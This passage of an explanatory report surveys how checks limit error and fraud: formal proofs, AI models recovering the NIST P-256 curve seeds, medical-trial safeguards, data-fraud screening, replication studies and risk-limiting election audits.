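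The exponent describes how the work grows with n, but leaves out any constant factor. For n = 10,000, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion. If each step of the new method carried a hypothetical thousandfold overhead, the method would save nothing at that size. Even with a proof of the exponent, a company that wanted faster software would have to time a working program. OpenAI also published a faster version of the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, and proved that it is the best possible among linear circuits. That proof does not cover other kinds of methods.

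A kernel can confirm a theorem without showing why it is true or where else the method would work. On 11 September, before any of these results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. After the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Tom Gur of Cambridge University called the progress unprecedented, and РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* noted that researchers would need time to work out where the new methods apply. A formal proof may be enough for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to build on it needs an explanation, and the author's skill still matters for that.

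### Proofs about software

Programmers can use the same approach to show that software has a particular property. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. A 16-byte input has 2^128 possible values, far too many to test one by one, but a proof can cover them all. The obstacle has been the labour involved, as verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. They described the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). One proof covers a library for RISC-V chips, a family of processors with an open design. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with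 a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Each part of that sentence limits the guarantee. If the set size were 64 bytes, the proof would cover every input of 64 bytes but none of 65, and an attacker can choose how much to send. The proof covers test programs that do one thing at a time, and other programs might use the library differently. It also rules out only memory errors, and a program without them can still give the wrong answer. These limits are not flaws in the proof, but a company that summed it up as "we have proved the library secure" would be asking customers to trust a claim that goes beyond what was proved.

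### A number without an explanation

For 26 years, much of the internet's security depended on numbers that nobody could explain. To prove its identity, a secure website can use a digital signature based on an elliptic curve, an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b that cryptographers solve with whole numbers, keeping only remainders after division by a large prime. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of standard curves, including P-256, now among the most widely used. For each curve, it gave a seed, a 160-bit number from which anyone could derive b. The P-256 seed begins C49D3608. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, had supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

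The derivation uses a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from a chosen result, so the NSA could not have started with a weak curve and calculated a seed for it. Filippo Valsorda, an Italian cryptographer, noted in 2023 that the standard described the curves as "verifiably at random". Outsiders could verify that a seed produced its curve, but not how many seeds the NSA had tried. If its mathematicians had secretly known of a weakness that affects one curve in a million, they could have tried a few million seeds and published one that gave a weak curve. The standard would still have passed every public check, because the retries would have been hidden.

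The NSA's reputation made the suspicion worse. Cloudflare's *How the NSA (may have) put a backdoor in RSA's cryptography* (2014) describes Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST had also approved and that allegedly contained an NSA backdoor. The standard included two unexplained points on an elliptic curve. Anyone who knew a certain relation between the points could predict the generator's output, and whoever picked them could have known that relation.

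Most specialists still trusted the NIST curves. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to have known in the 1990s of a weakness that everyone else had missed since. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish where the seeds came from. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, wrote that such doubt "chips away at trust", which is damaging even if the curves are sound.

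### Constants with a stated derivation

Designers can answer the suspicion that they chose constants to produce a weak curve by taking those constants from a source they obviously did not control. In 2005, a group of European cryptographers called Brainpool derived the seeds for its curves from the digits of π and e.

Designers who derive a curve from the digits of √2 could have chosen π instead. They also have to choose a hash function, a way of turning digits into bytes, and a rule for what to do when the first curve turns out to be unusable. If each of these four choices has eight reasonable options, there are 4,096 combinations, and a designer could defend any of them as natural. If a secret weakness affected one curve in 4,096, she would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one weak curve among them, and could then write an innocent explanation for the choices that produced it.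 A stated derivation reduces the designer's freedom without removing it, and readers can estimate how much is left by counting the alternatives she could have defended.

In *An elliptic curve everyone can trust*, the French company CryptoExperts objected that several standard curves still involve unjustified choices. It proposed to generate a new curve from the February 2016 draws of many national lotteries, so that "nobody (even us!)" could set a trap. Unlike the digits of π, lottery results are unknown in advance, so designers who publish their complete procedure before the draw cannot try out the alternatives first. They must also commit to using the result, or they could discard a draw they disliked and announce a new one.

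### The seeds came from a clock

The best lead on the origin of the NIST seeds came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician said to have generated them in 1997. He recalled that they came from hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but he had forgotten the exact wording. He died in 2023, and that year Valsorda offered a $12,288 bounty for it, tripled if the winner gave the money to charity.

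In October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model, without hints, how the seeds had been generated. The model solved the problem in under half an hour, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026). It set aside the story of the joke and guessed that the original programmer had used an ordinary 1990s random number generator, then tested 34 combinations of such generators against the published seeds. In several seeds, the leading bits of every 32-bit block were zero. This pattern had a one in 5,810 chance of occurring by accident and is typical of a family of generators that came with the C programming language.

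These generators follow a fixed formula, so the same starting value always gives the same sequence, and anyone who knows the internal state at one moment can run the sequence backwards. The seeds for P-256 and similar curves reveal only a little of that state at each step. Claude reconstructed the rest with a standard algorithm called lattice reduction and worked back to ten starting values. Each was a computer's clock reading, in seconds since 1970, from between May 1997 and April 1998. The seeds therefore had not come from Solinas's sentence, which people had searched for. He had apparently misremembered, and nobody has shown that he was lying.

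Readers can check this result without trusting Anthropic or its model. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), Valsorda describes how he wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds. He started the generator at 871696354, the Unix time for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and tested each 20-byte block of its output as a seed. The 1,842nd block was the P-256 seed.

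Coincidence is extremely unlikely. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. With the first 10,000 blocks after each second allowed, the procedure can produce about 630 billion seeds, out of 2^160 possible 160-bit numbers. The chance that an unrelated seed would be one of those 630 billion is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion.

A few details are still unexplained. The NSA's program skipped about half of the seeds that seem to have been valid, including the 876th block in the P-256 run. Valsorda considered several explanations, such as a bug that gave the wrong result half the time, but found none that fitted well. Anthropic could not find the source of the seed for B-163, a little-used curve. It also could not work out how the NSA chose the base points (the fixed starting points for calculations on each curve) for P-256 and three other curves.

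Valsorda defends the curves without assuming that the NSA acted in good faith. He assumed that it could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves after that second, which more than allows for the skipped ones. That would have given it about a billion curves to choose from, or 30 bits of freedom. The most worrying attack that cryptographers had described, steering the choice towards a small class of weak curves, needed 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many curves. A billion tries would still have been enough to find a curve with a weakness that affects one in a million, but outside cryptographers would then have had to miss this fairly common flaw for more than 25 years. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over their main rival, Curve25519, although methods designed to withstand quantum computers will soon replace both.

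## How do experimental sciences limit what a researcher can distort or invent?

Unlike mathematicians, experimenters cannot put all their evidence on the page and can only describe it. Readers of a medical trial's report did not see the doctors recruit the patients, examine them or type the results into a spreadsheet. At each stage, researchers make choices that could distort the result, sometimes without noticing. Scientists have developed procedures that remove some of those choices. Most of the evidence on how well these procedures work comes from medicine and psychology.

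### Choosing who gets the treatment

If a surgeon believes that a new drug relieves pain after operations and decides which patients receive it, she may pick those who seem likely to recover well, and the drug will look effective even if it does nothing. Similar problems arise when patients choose for themselves. Studies that only observed patients suggested that vitamin E prevented heart attacks, sodium fluoride prevented spinal fractures, and high doses of aspirin worked better than low ones. According to *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials*, randomised trials later showed that all three treatments were useless or harmful.

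In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the groups should differ only by luck when treatment starts. But randomisation does not help much if the doctor enrolling patients can see the list of assignments. If she knows that the next patient will get a placebo, she can enrol a frail patient at once, or find a reason to delay a fitter one until the next place on the drug comes up. Every assignment follows the list, yet the fitter patients end up on the drug. She might not realise she is doing this, since, as *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* points out, knowing the next assignment may affect how she describes the trial to each patient.

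Organisers of a randomised trial can prevent recruiters from steering particular patients towards one treatment by hiding the list of upcoming assignments from them, a precaution called allocation concealment. It dates at least to the British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948, which most historians regard as the first properly conducted randomised trial. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill drew up the random sequence, and the organisers sealed the assignments in envelopes marked only with a number and the name of the hospital. A recruiter could still open an envelope early or hold it to the light. Many trials now keep the list at a central office, which reveals each assignment only after the patient has joined.

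Schulz and colleagues (1995), in *Empirical evidence of bias*, examined 250 trials of treatments in pregnancy and childbirth, drawn from 33 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of similar trials. They compared the trials' odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a ratio further below 1 means a larger benefit. On average, odds ratios were 41% lower in trials with inadequate concealment than in trials that had concealed the list properly, and 30% lower in trials whose reports left the matter unclear. With a 41% difference, a treatment that reduced the odds of a bad outcome by a fifth in a well-concealed trial (an odds ratio of 0.80) would seem to cut them by more than half in a badly concealed one (about 0.47).

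Later research suggests that the effect is usually much smaller. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), including Schulz himself, surveyed 41 studies of this kind in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*. They found an average exaggeration of only 8% for inadequate concealment, which would turn 0.80 into 0.74. Even that 8% may not be due to concealment alone, because researchers who neglect it may be careless in other ways too, and statisticians can adjust only for the faults that a trial's report reveals.

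### Judging the outcome

At the end of the trial, an assessor judges how each patient is doing. Whether a patient has died is rarely in doubt, but pain, mobility and wound healing are matters of judgement, and an assessor who hopes the drug works may settle doubtful cases in its favour. In a blinded assessment, the assessor does not know who received which treatment. Organisers often blind the patients too, by giving the comparison group an identical-looking pill.

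Blinded and unblinded trials may differ in other ways, so comparing them has the same weakness as comparing trials with and without concealment. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2012 paper, *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, by looking for trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor had judged the same outcome. Their main analysis included 21 such trials, most of them with subjective outcomes. They found that, on average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%, although they misclassified a median of only 3% of patients.

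A few errors can make a useless drug look effective. In a hypothetical trial with 100 patients in each group, ten in each are still in severe pain after a week. The drug has done nothing, so the odds ratio is 1. An unblinded assessor wrongly records two of the ten on the drug as better, and two patients in the other group as still in severe pain when they are not. She has misjudged only 2% of the 200 patients and would agree with a blinded colleague about the rest. But the odds ratio is now 0.64, so the drug seems to cut the odds of severe pain by more than a third.

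In 2025 Salazar, Moustgaard, Bracchiglione, Hróbjartsson and others updated the comparison with 66 trials and found an average exaggeration of about 29%. The main contrary evidence is *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects* (2020), which covered 74 meta-analyses and found practically no average difference between trials described as double-blind and other trials. It suggested that blinding might matter less than people think, or that other differences between the trials had hidden its effect, but still recommended blinding as a safeguard.

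The studies with two assessors are better evidence about bias in judging, since both assessors see the same patients. But researchers who hire two sets of assessors may do so because they already expect bias, so the average bias in other trials could be lower. Wang and colleagues concluded with high certainty that unblinded assessors exaggerate subjective outcomes. They found a larger effect, with moderate certainty, when patients who knew their treatment reported their own symptoms.

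Blinding works only while the treatment assignments stay hidden. An obvious side effect can reveal who is taking the drug, and a dishonest assessor can ask the patient. Someone also has to keep the list that links patients to treatments, and that person must keep it secret. Blinding also doesn't stop a researcher from changing the numbers after the assessor has written them down.

### Choosing what to report

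By the end of her trial, the surgeon may have recorded pain on the first, third and seventh days, along with doses of painkillers, hours of sleep and days in hospital. If she has to preregister the main outcome in a public register, she cannot simply pick whichever of these turns out best. The best-known register of medical trials is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government opened in 2000.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines 55 large heart trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American government agency. The trials tested drugs or dietary supplements and met criteria that included direct costs of more than $500,000 a year. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later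 trials had been registered before publication, and only two (8%) reported such a benefit.

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the investigators reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If they had not declared the main outcome in advance, they might have presented that measure as the main one. Kaplan and Irvin thought the share of successful trials might then have stayed about the same.

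However, registration went from none of the trials to all of them at a single date, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin considered several possibilities. The share of trials using placebos barely changed, from 60% to 64%, so the drop is unlikely to reflect a shift towards comparing new drugs with effective older ones, which makes a benefit harder to find. Publication bias was also unlikely, because researchers publish almost all trials of this size. Better routine care was harder to rule out, since a new drug adds less when patients are already doing well. Another possible explanation was that the NHLBI had become more involved in running the trials.

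The earlier and later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list also tended to have different main outcomes, but this cannot explain most of the drop in the share showing a benefit. Sixteen of the 30 earlier trials had a main outcome such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which a drug may improve without preventing heart attacks. Twenty-one of the 25 later trials counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events. Among the trials that counted such events, 7 of the 14 earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

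The timing of registration is a harder problem. Kaplan and Irvin required only that a trial had registered before publication, and 18 of the 25 had started before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist. Their investigators may still have named the outcome before anyone knew the results, especially in blinded trials, but the registration date does not prove that they did. Kaplan and Irvin said their study could not show that registration had caused the change. Registration probably explains part of it, but 55 trials are too few to show how much.

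### Acceptance before the results

A preregistered study can still go unpublished if journals reject it for an unexciting result. In a registered report, the journal reviews the research question and methods and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. If an author follows the approved plan, finding an effect therefore doesn't improve the chance of publication.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly selected ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

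Researchers may choose the new format for claims they already doubt, such as a famous finding they want to repeat. This would lower the 44%, but it would not explain the 96%. Suppose every hypothesis in ordinary psychology were true and each study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a common target when researchers plan a sample. If they reported everything, only 80% of the papers would have positive results. To reach 96%, psychologists would have to be right almost every time and run studies that almost always detect the effect. It is much more likely that many negative results went unpublished, or that researchers turned them into positive ones.

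How much ordinary preregistration limits a researcher depends on how precise the plan is and whether the researcher follows it. The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who check published work, asked 67 independent teams to examine 64 articles from 2024 and 2025 in the journal *Psychological Science*. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that 50 of the 67 reviews concerned articles with at least one preregistered study. More than 90% of the plans named the hypotheses, the main outcome and the statistical model. Fewer than half explained how the researchers would clean the data, and fewer than one in ten included a correction for testing several hypotheses. A researcher could follow a plan with these gaps and still have many ways to analyse the results.

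Authors departed from the plan in 42 of the 50 articles, and in 17 of those they disclosed none of the departures. A departure is not necessarily suspicious, because a researcher may discover that a questionnaire was faulty or that a statistical model does not fit. The teams could find the departures only because the plans existed, but they had to compare each article with its plan line by line. Few readers will do that, so preregistration needs someone whose job is to make the comparison.

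A dishonest researcher can get around preregistration by running the experiment in secret, seeing what works, and then registering a plan to do exactly that. A registered report makes this harder, since reviewers may insist on a different design. But if she is willing to invent data, she can do so for whatever design the reviewers approve.

### Inspecting individual patients' records

In early 2017 John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, began testing the data in every randomised trial submitted to the journal. He described the results in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020).

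Carlisle first used a test that needs only the published averages for each group before treatment, such as age, height and weight. Statisticians can calculate how far apart these averages should be if patients were assigned at random. Groups that differ too much, or match too closely, suggest that something is wrong. *The New England Journal of Medicine* had used this test to choose trials to investigate, which led to the retraction of PREDIMED, a well-known study of diet. But at a threshold of one in a hundred, the test would have missed 61 of the 73 trials in which Carlisle eventually found false data.

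Carlisle could do much more with a spreadsheet that had a row for each patient. A typical paper gave him about ten averages from before treatment, whereas the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. People who invent data often copy blocks of numbers or change existing ones slightly, and this leaves patterns:

- He coloured the cells by value, so that repeated numbers stood out within rows and columns.
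- He plotted each column in the authors' order to look for repeated sequences, and used simulations to estimate how often chance would produce them.
- He separated the digits after the decimal point and checked how often each one appeared, because someone who alters 71.4 to 68.4 may leave the last digit alone.
- He recalculated the averages and statistical tests and compared them with those in the manuscript.

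One spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns, and Carlisle found the copied segments only when he sorted the patients by age, height and weight. He spent more than 24 hours on it, and by then the journal had already published the trial. In another case he noticed repeated sequences only at the paper's fourth revision, and the authors said an uncredited medical student had made up the numbers. Three trials from one group of authors shared some patients, but with different ages, heights or weights. Occasionally he could spot a problem from the manuscript alone. One manuscript reported 32 rates, and the number of patients was even in every one, such as 26 or 66 out of 100. If odd and even numbers are equally likely, that should happen about once in four billion trials.

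Carlisle found false data in 67 of the 153 trials for which he had spreadsheets (44%), but in only 6 of the other 373 (2%). He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were bad enough to require retraction. Zombies made up 26% of the trials with spreadsheets and 1% of those without.

Carlisle did not request spreadsheets at random, so these figures do not show that a spreadsheet makes an editor 20 times as likely to detect the same false trial. Until March 2019, he asked mainly when something already looked suspicious, and obtained spreadsheets for only 16 of 314 trials. After that, the journal routinely requested them for trials from seven countries that submitted many: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

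The first part of the problem is small, because Carlisle found false data in 59 of 137 spreadsheets (43%) even when the early requests are left out. The second part is harder to dismiss, but his figures can be compared within each country before and after the new policy. The table gives the share of all submitted trials in which he found false data, with or without a spreadsheet.

| Country | Before the policy | After the policy |
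|---|---|---|
| China | 4 of 47 (9%) | 23 of 49 (47%) |
| South Korea | 2 of 61 (3%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| India | 1 of 27 (4%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Japan | 0 of 19 (0%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Egypt | 5 of 25 (20%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |

The share rose in all five countries, from 12 of 179 trials overall to 44 of 115. That increase is closer to sixfold than twentyfold, but still very large. Most of it probably reflects what could be seen in the spreadsheets, since it is hard to believe that authors in all five countries suddenly became so much less honest in the spring of 2019.

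The 44% is not the rate of fraud in medical trials, because Carlisle counted copied data, impossible values and wrong calculations as false, and some of these were honest mistakes. He also knew where each trial came from, and acknowledged that his suspicions might have led him to find more false data in submissions from China and Egypt. A colleague could have removed the authors' names and countries before he opened the files, the same precaution that researchers take with assessors in trials. Calling a trial a "zombie" was his own judgement, although he published his reasons for each one.

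Later work at the journal suggests that asking for the data is useful in itself. Between June 2023 and February 2024, its editors requested patient data for every randomised trial that reached peer review. Bramley (2025), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, reports that authors sent the data for 59 of the 68 trials. For six trials, authors reported errors in their own manuscripts after receiving the request, before anyone had examined the files. One group withdrew its paper without sending any data. Editors could not have picked out the bad trials from their authors' profiles. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, found that problematic trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but nothing else reliably distinguished them.

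Authors can submit a rejected paper to another journal, and these hidden retries undermine screening much as they undermine statistical tests. Carlisle found that 24 of the trials with false data later appeared in print, including 15 zombies. Confidentiality rules prevented his journal from warning others before publication. If every journal caught 80% of false trials and decided independently, an author who submitted a false trial to up to five journals in turn would still have a 67% chance of publishing it.

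A worst-case author would also avoid copying and pasting. She could write a short program that randomly generates realistic ages, weights and pain scores, with the right correlations between them, and Carlisle's tests would detect little. To catch her, someone would have to compare the spreadsheet with the patients' medical records at the hospital, or ask some of the patients whether they took part.

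### Rerunning the calculations

Other researchers can check a published study by running the same analysis on the same data, analysing the same data in a different way, or collecting new data. A large American programme called SCORE, with funding from the defence research agency DARPA, tried all three on social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Their three main papers appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

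Running the same analysis on the same data should give the same result every time, so this is the easiest check to pass. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 papers, but only 144 had data available. The team reconstructed the data for 38 more from original sources. Of the 143 papers they assessed, they reproduced 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the original effect. They succeeded more often with recent papers and with papers from journals that require data sharing.

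A successful rerun may cover only the last stage of the work. The teams that examined *Psychological Science* fully reproduced 58% of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28% from the raw data. Brodeur and colleagues explain that the teams had difficulty reconstructing how the authors had cleaned the data, excluded participants and built their variables. A researcher who wanted to drop inconvenient participants would do so at this stage, and anyone who reran only her final analysis would get the published numbers without noticing the omission.

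Rerunning the calculations can expose an author who typed a false number into a table or reported a test she never ran, but it cannot expose invented data, since the same invented numbers always give the same answer. If Toner-Rodgers had posted his spreadsheet with his preprint, his results might have reproduced perfectly.

### Giving the same data to other analysts

Other analysts can take the same data and question and choose their own way to answer it. For each of 100 studies in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently re-analysed one claim. About 74% of the re-analyses reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

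The Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, where one of the analysts works, reported in *In social science research, the same data often leads to different conclusions* that there were 504 re-analyses in all. By the strictest standard, in which every analyst had to agree with the original conclusion, only 34% of the studies were fully robust. If every re-analysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing, all five re-analyses of a study would agree only 22% of the time. The higher actual figure suggests that some findings hold up under almost any reasonable analysis, while others depend heavily on the analyst's choices.

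Having independent analysts reanalyze the same data is good at catching a researcher who tried many analyses and reported the one that worked, because the analysts are unlikely to make the same choices. It doesn't require suspecting the researcher, since an honest one may have happened on an unusual analysis at the first attempt. But the analysts have to take the data as given, so a forger who invents data with a strong, clear effect will do better on this test than an honest researcher whose data show a weak one.

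### Repeating the experiment

Of the three, only new data do not come from the original author. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. The replicators used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 49% of the papers, a significant effect in a different direction for another 10%, and no significant effect for about 40%.

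The effects were also much smaller. Measured as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the median effect fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was to be expected, because the team had selected only positive results, which are more likely than others to have been inflated by chance.

These results do not show that half of the claims were false, let alone fraudulent. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, but a smaller effect is easier to miss. A study large enough to have that chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 has only about a 44% chance of detecting one of 0.10. Many of the failed replications could therefore have missed real effects that were smaller than first reported. A replication can also fail because the participants, the country or the decade is different.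 The team acknowledged that they had replicated the papers that were feasible to replicate, which may not be typical.

The answer also depends on what counts as success. The team tried 13 definitions, and the share of successful replications ranged from 29% to 75%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested these definitions on simulated studies of similar sizes and found that none could reliably settle whether a replication had succeeded. One original study and one replication often do not contain enough information to tell. When he combined each original study with its replication and corrected for likely bias in the original, 59% to 81% of the pairs showed some effect, depending on the method. The size of that effect was usually much closer to the replication's estimate than to the original's.

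Replication can expose an invented effect even when the forged data look natural. But an honest researcher's result can also fail to replicate because she was unlucky, so a failed replication is a reason to examine the original records, not proof of fraud. A researcher who knows her field well can also escape detection by inventing data for a claim that is probably true, and her reputation will improve if others confirm it. Some claims cannot be replicated at all because they concern a single event or a company that gives no other researchers access.

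## How can an election count or a warhead inspection convince people who distrust each other?

Nobody can rerun an election to see whether the same candidate wins. Ballots are secret so that a voter's boss or husband can't check how she voted, which means officials can't publish everyone's votes for each voter to check her own. The losing side therefore has to accept the result without seeing all the evidence. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because a country that agrees to dismantle warheads will not show foreigners how it built them.

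### Voting machines that nobody has to trust

Most American voters fill in paper ballots, which scanners count. A scanner's program may contain a bug, or someone may have tampered with it. Officials can test the machines, but a malicious program might count correctly during tests and miscount on election day. The program is also too large for anyone to be sure of finding every fault by reading it.

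Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a requirement called software independence in a draft for the committee that drew up American voting standards. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome of an election. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, suggested testing a system by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all its software. If the adversary could then change the winner without fear of detection, the system is software-dependent.

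A touchscreen machine that keeps no paper record fails this test, because a recount could only repeat what the software had stored. A scanner passes if officials keep the paper ballots, since they can count them by hand. They can also use the ballots to correct a wrong result without holding a new election, a property Rivest called strong software independence. But the paper helps only if somebody checks it, and counting every ballot by hand after every election would take a lot of work.

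### Auditing a primary in Boulder

In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly drawn ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get it, they count every ballot. Colorado has held these audits since 2017. Boulder County's *2026 Primary Post-Election Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA)* (2026) describes one from July 2026, which went as follows:

1. The county stored its 100,423 ballot cards in sealed containers and listed how many each container held. This list is the ballot manifest. Before a container is opened, a team with members from both main parties has to compare its seal with the one in the custody log.
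2. The county uploaded the scanners' record of the votes on each card. The scanners had also printed a number on every card, so that auditors could later match the paper to the record.
3. State officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting, which gave the seed 49006417086137856424.
4. A program used the seed to choose 289 cards. Anyone with the seed and the program's code can repeat the selection.
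5. The teams fetched those cards and entered the votes they saw on the paper, and software compared the entries with the scanners' record.
6. Since all 289 matched, the audit stopped after one round. If there had been enough discrepancies, the teams would have had to draw more cards.

### Why a few hundred ballots can be enough

Suppose scanners count 100,000 ballots and report a result of 51,000 to 49,000. Moving one ballot from the reported winner to the loser reduces the 2,000-vote margin by two, so 1,000 such corrections would produce a tie. If the reported winner did not win, the scanners must therefore have misrecorded at least 1% of the ballots. In that case, a ballot drawn at random has at most a 99% chance of matching its record, and the chance that 298 randomly drawn ballots all match is at most 0.99^298, or about 5%.

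This calculation doesn't depend on the number of ballots cast, so 298 would also be enough for an election with ten million. The margin matters much more. Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) reports that James Talarico beat Ken Paxton by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about ten million ballots. By the same arithmetic, about 50 matching ballots would be enough to confirm his win, but a margin of 0.2% would require about 3,000.

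The 5% in the example is the audit's risk limit. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines this as the largest chance that an audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong, whether because of a bug, a mistake or fraud. Someone who rigs the scanners and knows every detail of the audit still has at least a 95% chance of triggering a full count, because she cannot know which ballots the dice will select. The chance that the wrong candidate takes office also depends on how often the scanners name the wrong winner. If they did so in one election in 1,000, and audits missed 5% of those cases, the error would survive in one election in 20,000.

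Colorado sets its limit at 3%. One contest Boulder audited was a Republican congressional primary in which Kelley Anne Dennison led Christina Blunt by 2,721 votes within the county. If Blunt had really led there, the scanners must have misrecorded at least 1,361 cards. The chance that 289 random cards would include none of them is about 2%.

Auditors also need a rule for discrepancies, since a scanner will sometimes miss a faint mark. With a risk limit of 10% and a margin of 2%, Lindeman and Stark's rule requires 240 ballots if there are no errors. If the scanner missed one vote for the loser, the requirement rises to 310. If it gave one of the loser's votes to the winner, the requirement rises to 590, because a working scanner should almost never do that. If errors keep turning up, the requirement keeps rising until the auditors end up counting every ballot.

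In 2022 several Colorado counties had to draw a second sample after finding discrepancies in local races, according to CPR News' *Colorado’s ballot counting machines tallied votes securely and accurately, post-election audit finds* (2022). Human error during the audit usually caused such discrepancies. None of the state's audits had yet led to a full recount.

These small samples are possible only because the scanners keep a record of each ballot. If the scanners report only totals, auditors can draw a sample of ballots and see whether the winner leads in it, as in a poll. At a 10% risk limit, with the winner at 52% of the vote, Lindeman and Stark expect this method to take 3,860 ballots, while their rule for audits with a record of each ballot requires 120.

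Some states compare whole batches of ballots with the machine's total for each batch, which takes more counting. Suppose officials store the 100,000 ballots in the example in 1,000 batches of 100. A cheat could put all 1,000 false records into ten batches. The auditors would then have to draw about 260 batches, or 26,000 ballots, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

### Stopping early without cheating

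An auditor can check the evidence after every ballot and stop once it favours the reported winner, because audits use a test that allows for any number of checks. Without such a test, the auditor would be repeating the mistake of psychologists who collect data until they get a significant result.

In one of Lindeman and Stark's examples, the reported winner has 60% of the vote and the auditors keep a running score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 1.18 for each ballot for the winner and by 0.82 for each ballot for anyone else, and they stop if it passes 9.9. If the contest was really a tie, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar has at most about a one in ten chance of reaching ten dollars, however long she plays, so the risk limit is 10%. If the reported winner lost, the game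 is worse than fair and the chance is lower still. But if he has about 60%, the score tends to grow. If the first 14 ballots were all for him, the audit would end there, since 1.18^14 is 10.15.

In *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, the statistician Philip Stark (2020) later reduced audits of many kinds of election to questions about whether the average of a list of numbers is greater than one half. In an ordinary contest, auditors can score a ballot 1 if it is for the winner, 0 if it is for a particular loser and ½ if it is for neither. The winner beat that loser exactly when the average score is above ½. If 100 voters split 45, 40 and 15 among three candidates, the winner's average is 0.525 against the runner-up and 0.65 against the third candidate.

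The auditors put the burden of proof on the reported result by first assuming that each average is ½ or less, meaning that the reported winner did not win. They may stop only when the sample lets them reject that assumption for every loser, and otherwise they count all the ballots. The same method, with different scoring, covers elections in which voters rank the candidates or approve of several.

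### The paper has to be genuine

A risk-limiting audit lets people check an election result without trusting the vote-counting software, but they still have to trust the paper ballots. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) lists three assumptions: the ballots show what voters intended and nobody has altered them since, the ballots to be checked are chosen at random, and officials know how many ballots there are.

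If someone rigs the scanners and swaps the paper ballots to match, the audit will find no discrepancies. Swapping only the paper could do even more harm, because the auditors would notice that the ballots disagree with the scanners' records, carry out a full hand count of the false ballots, and replace a correct result with a wrong one.

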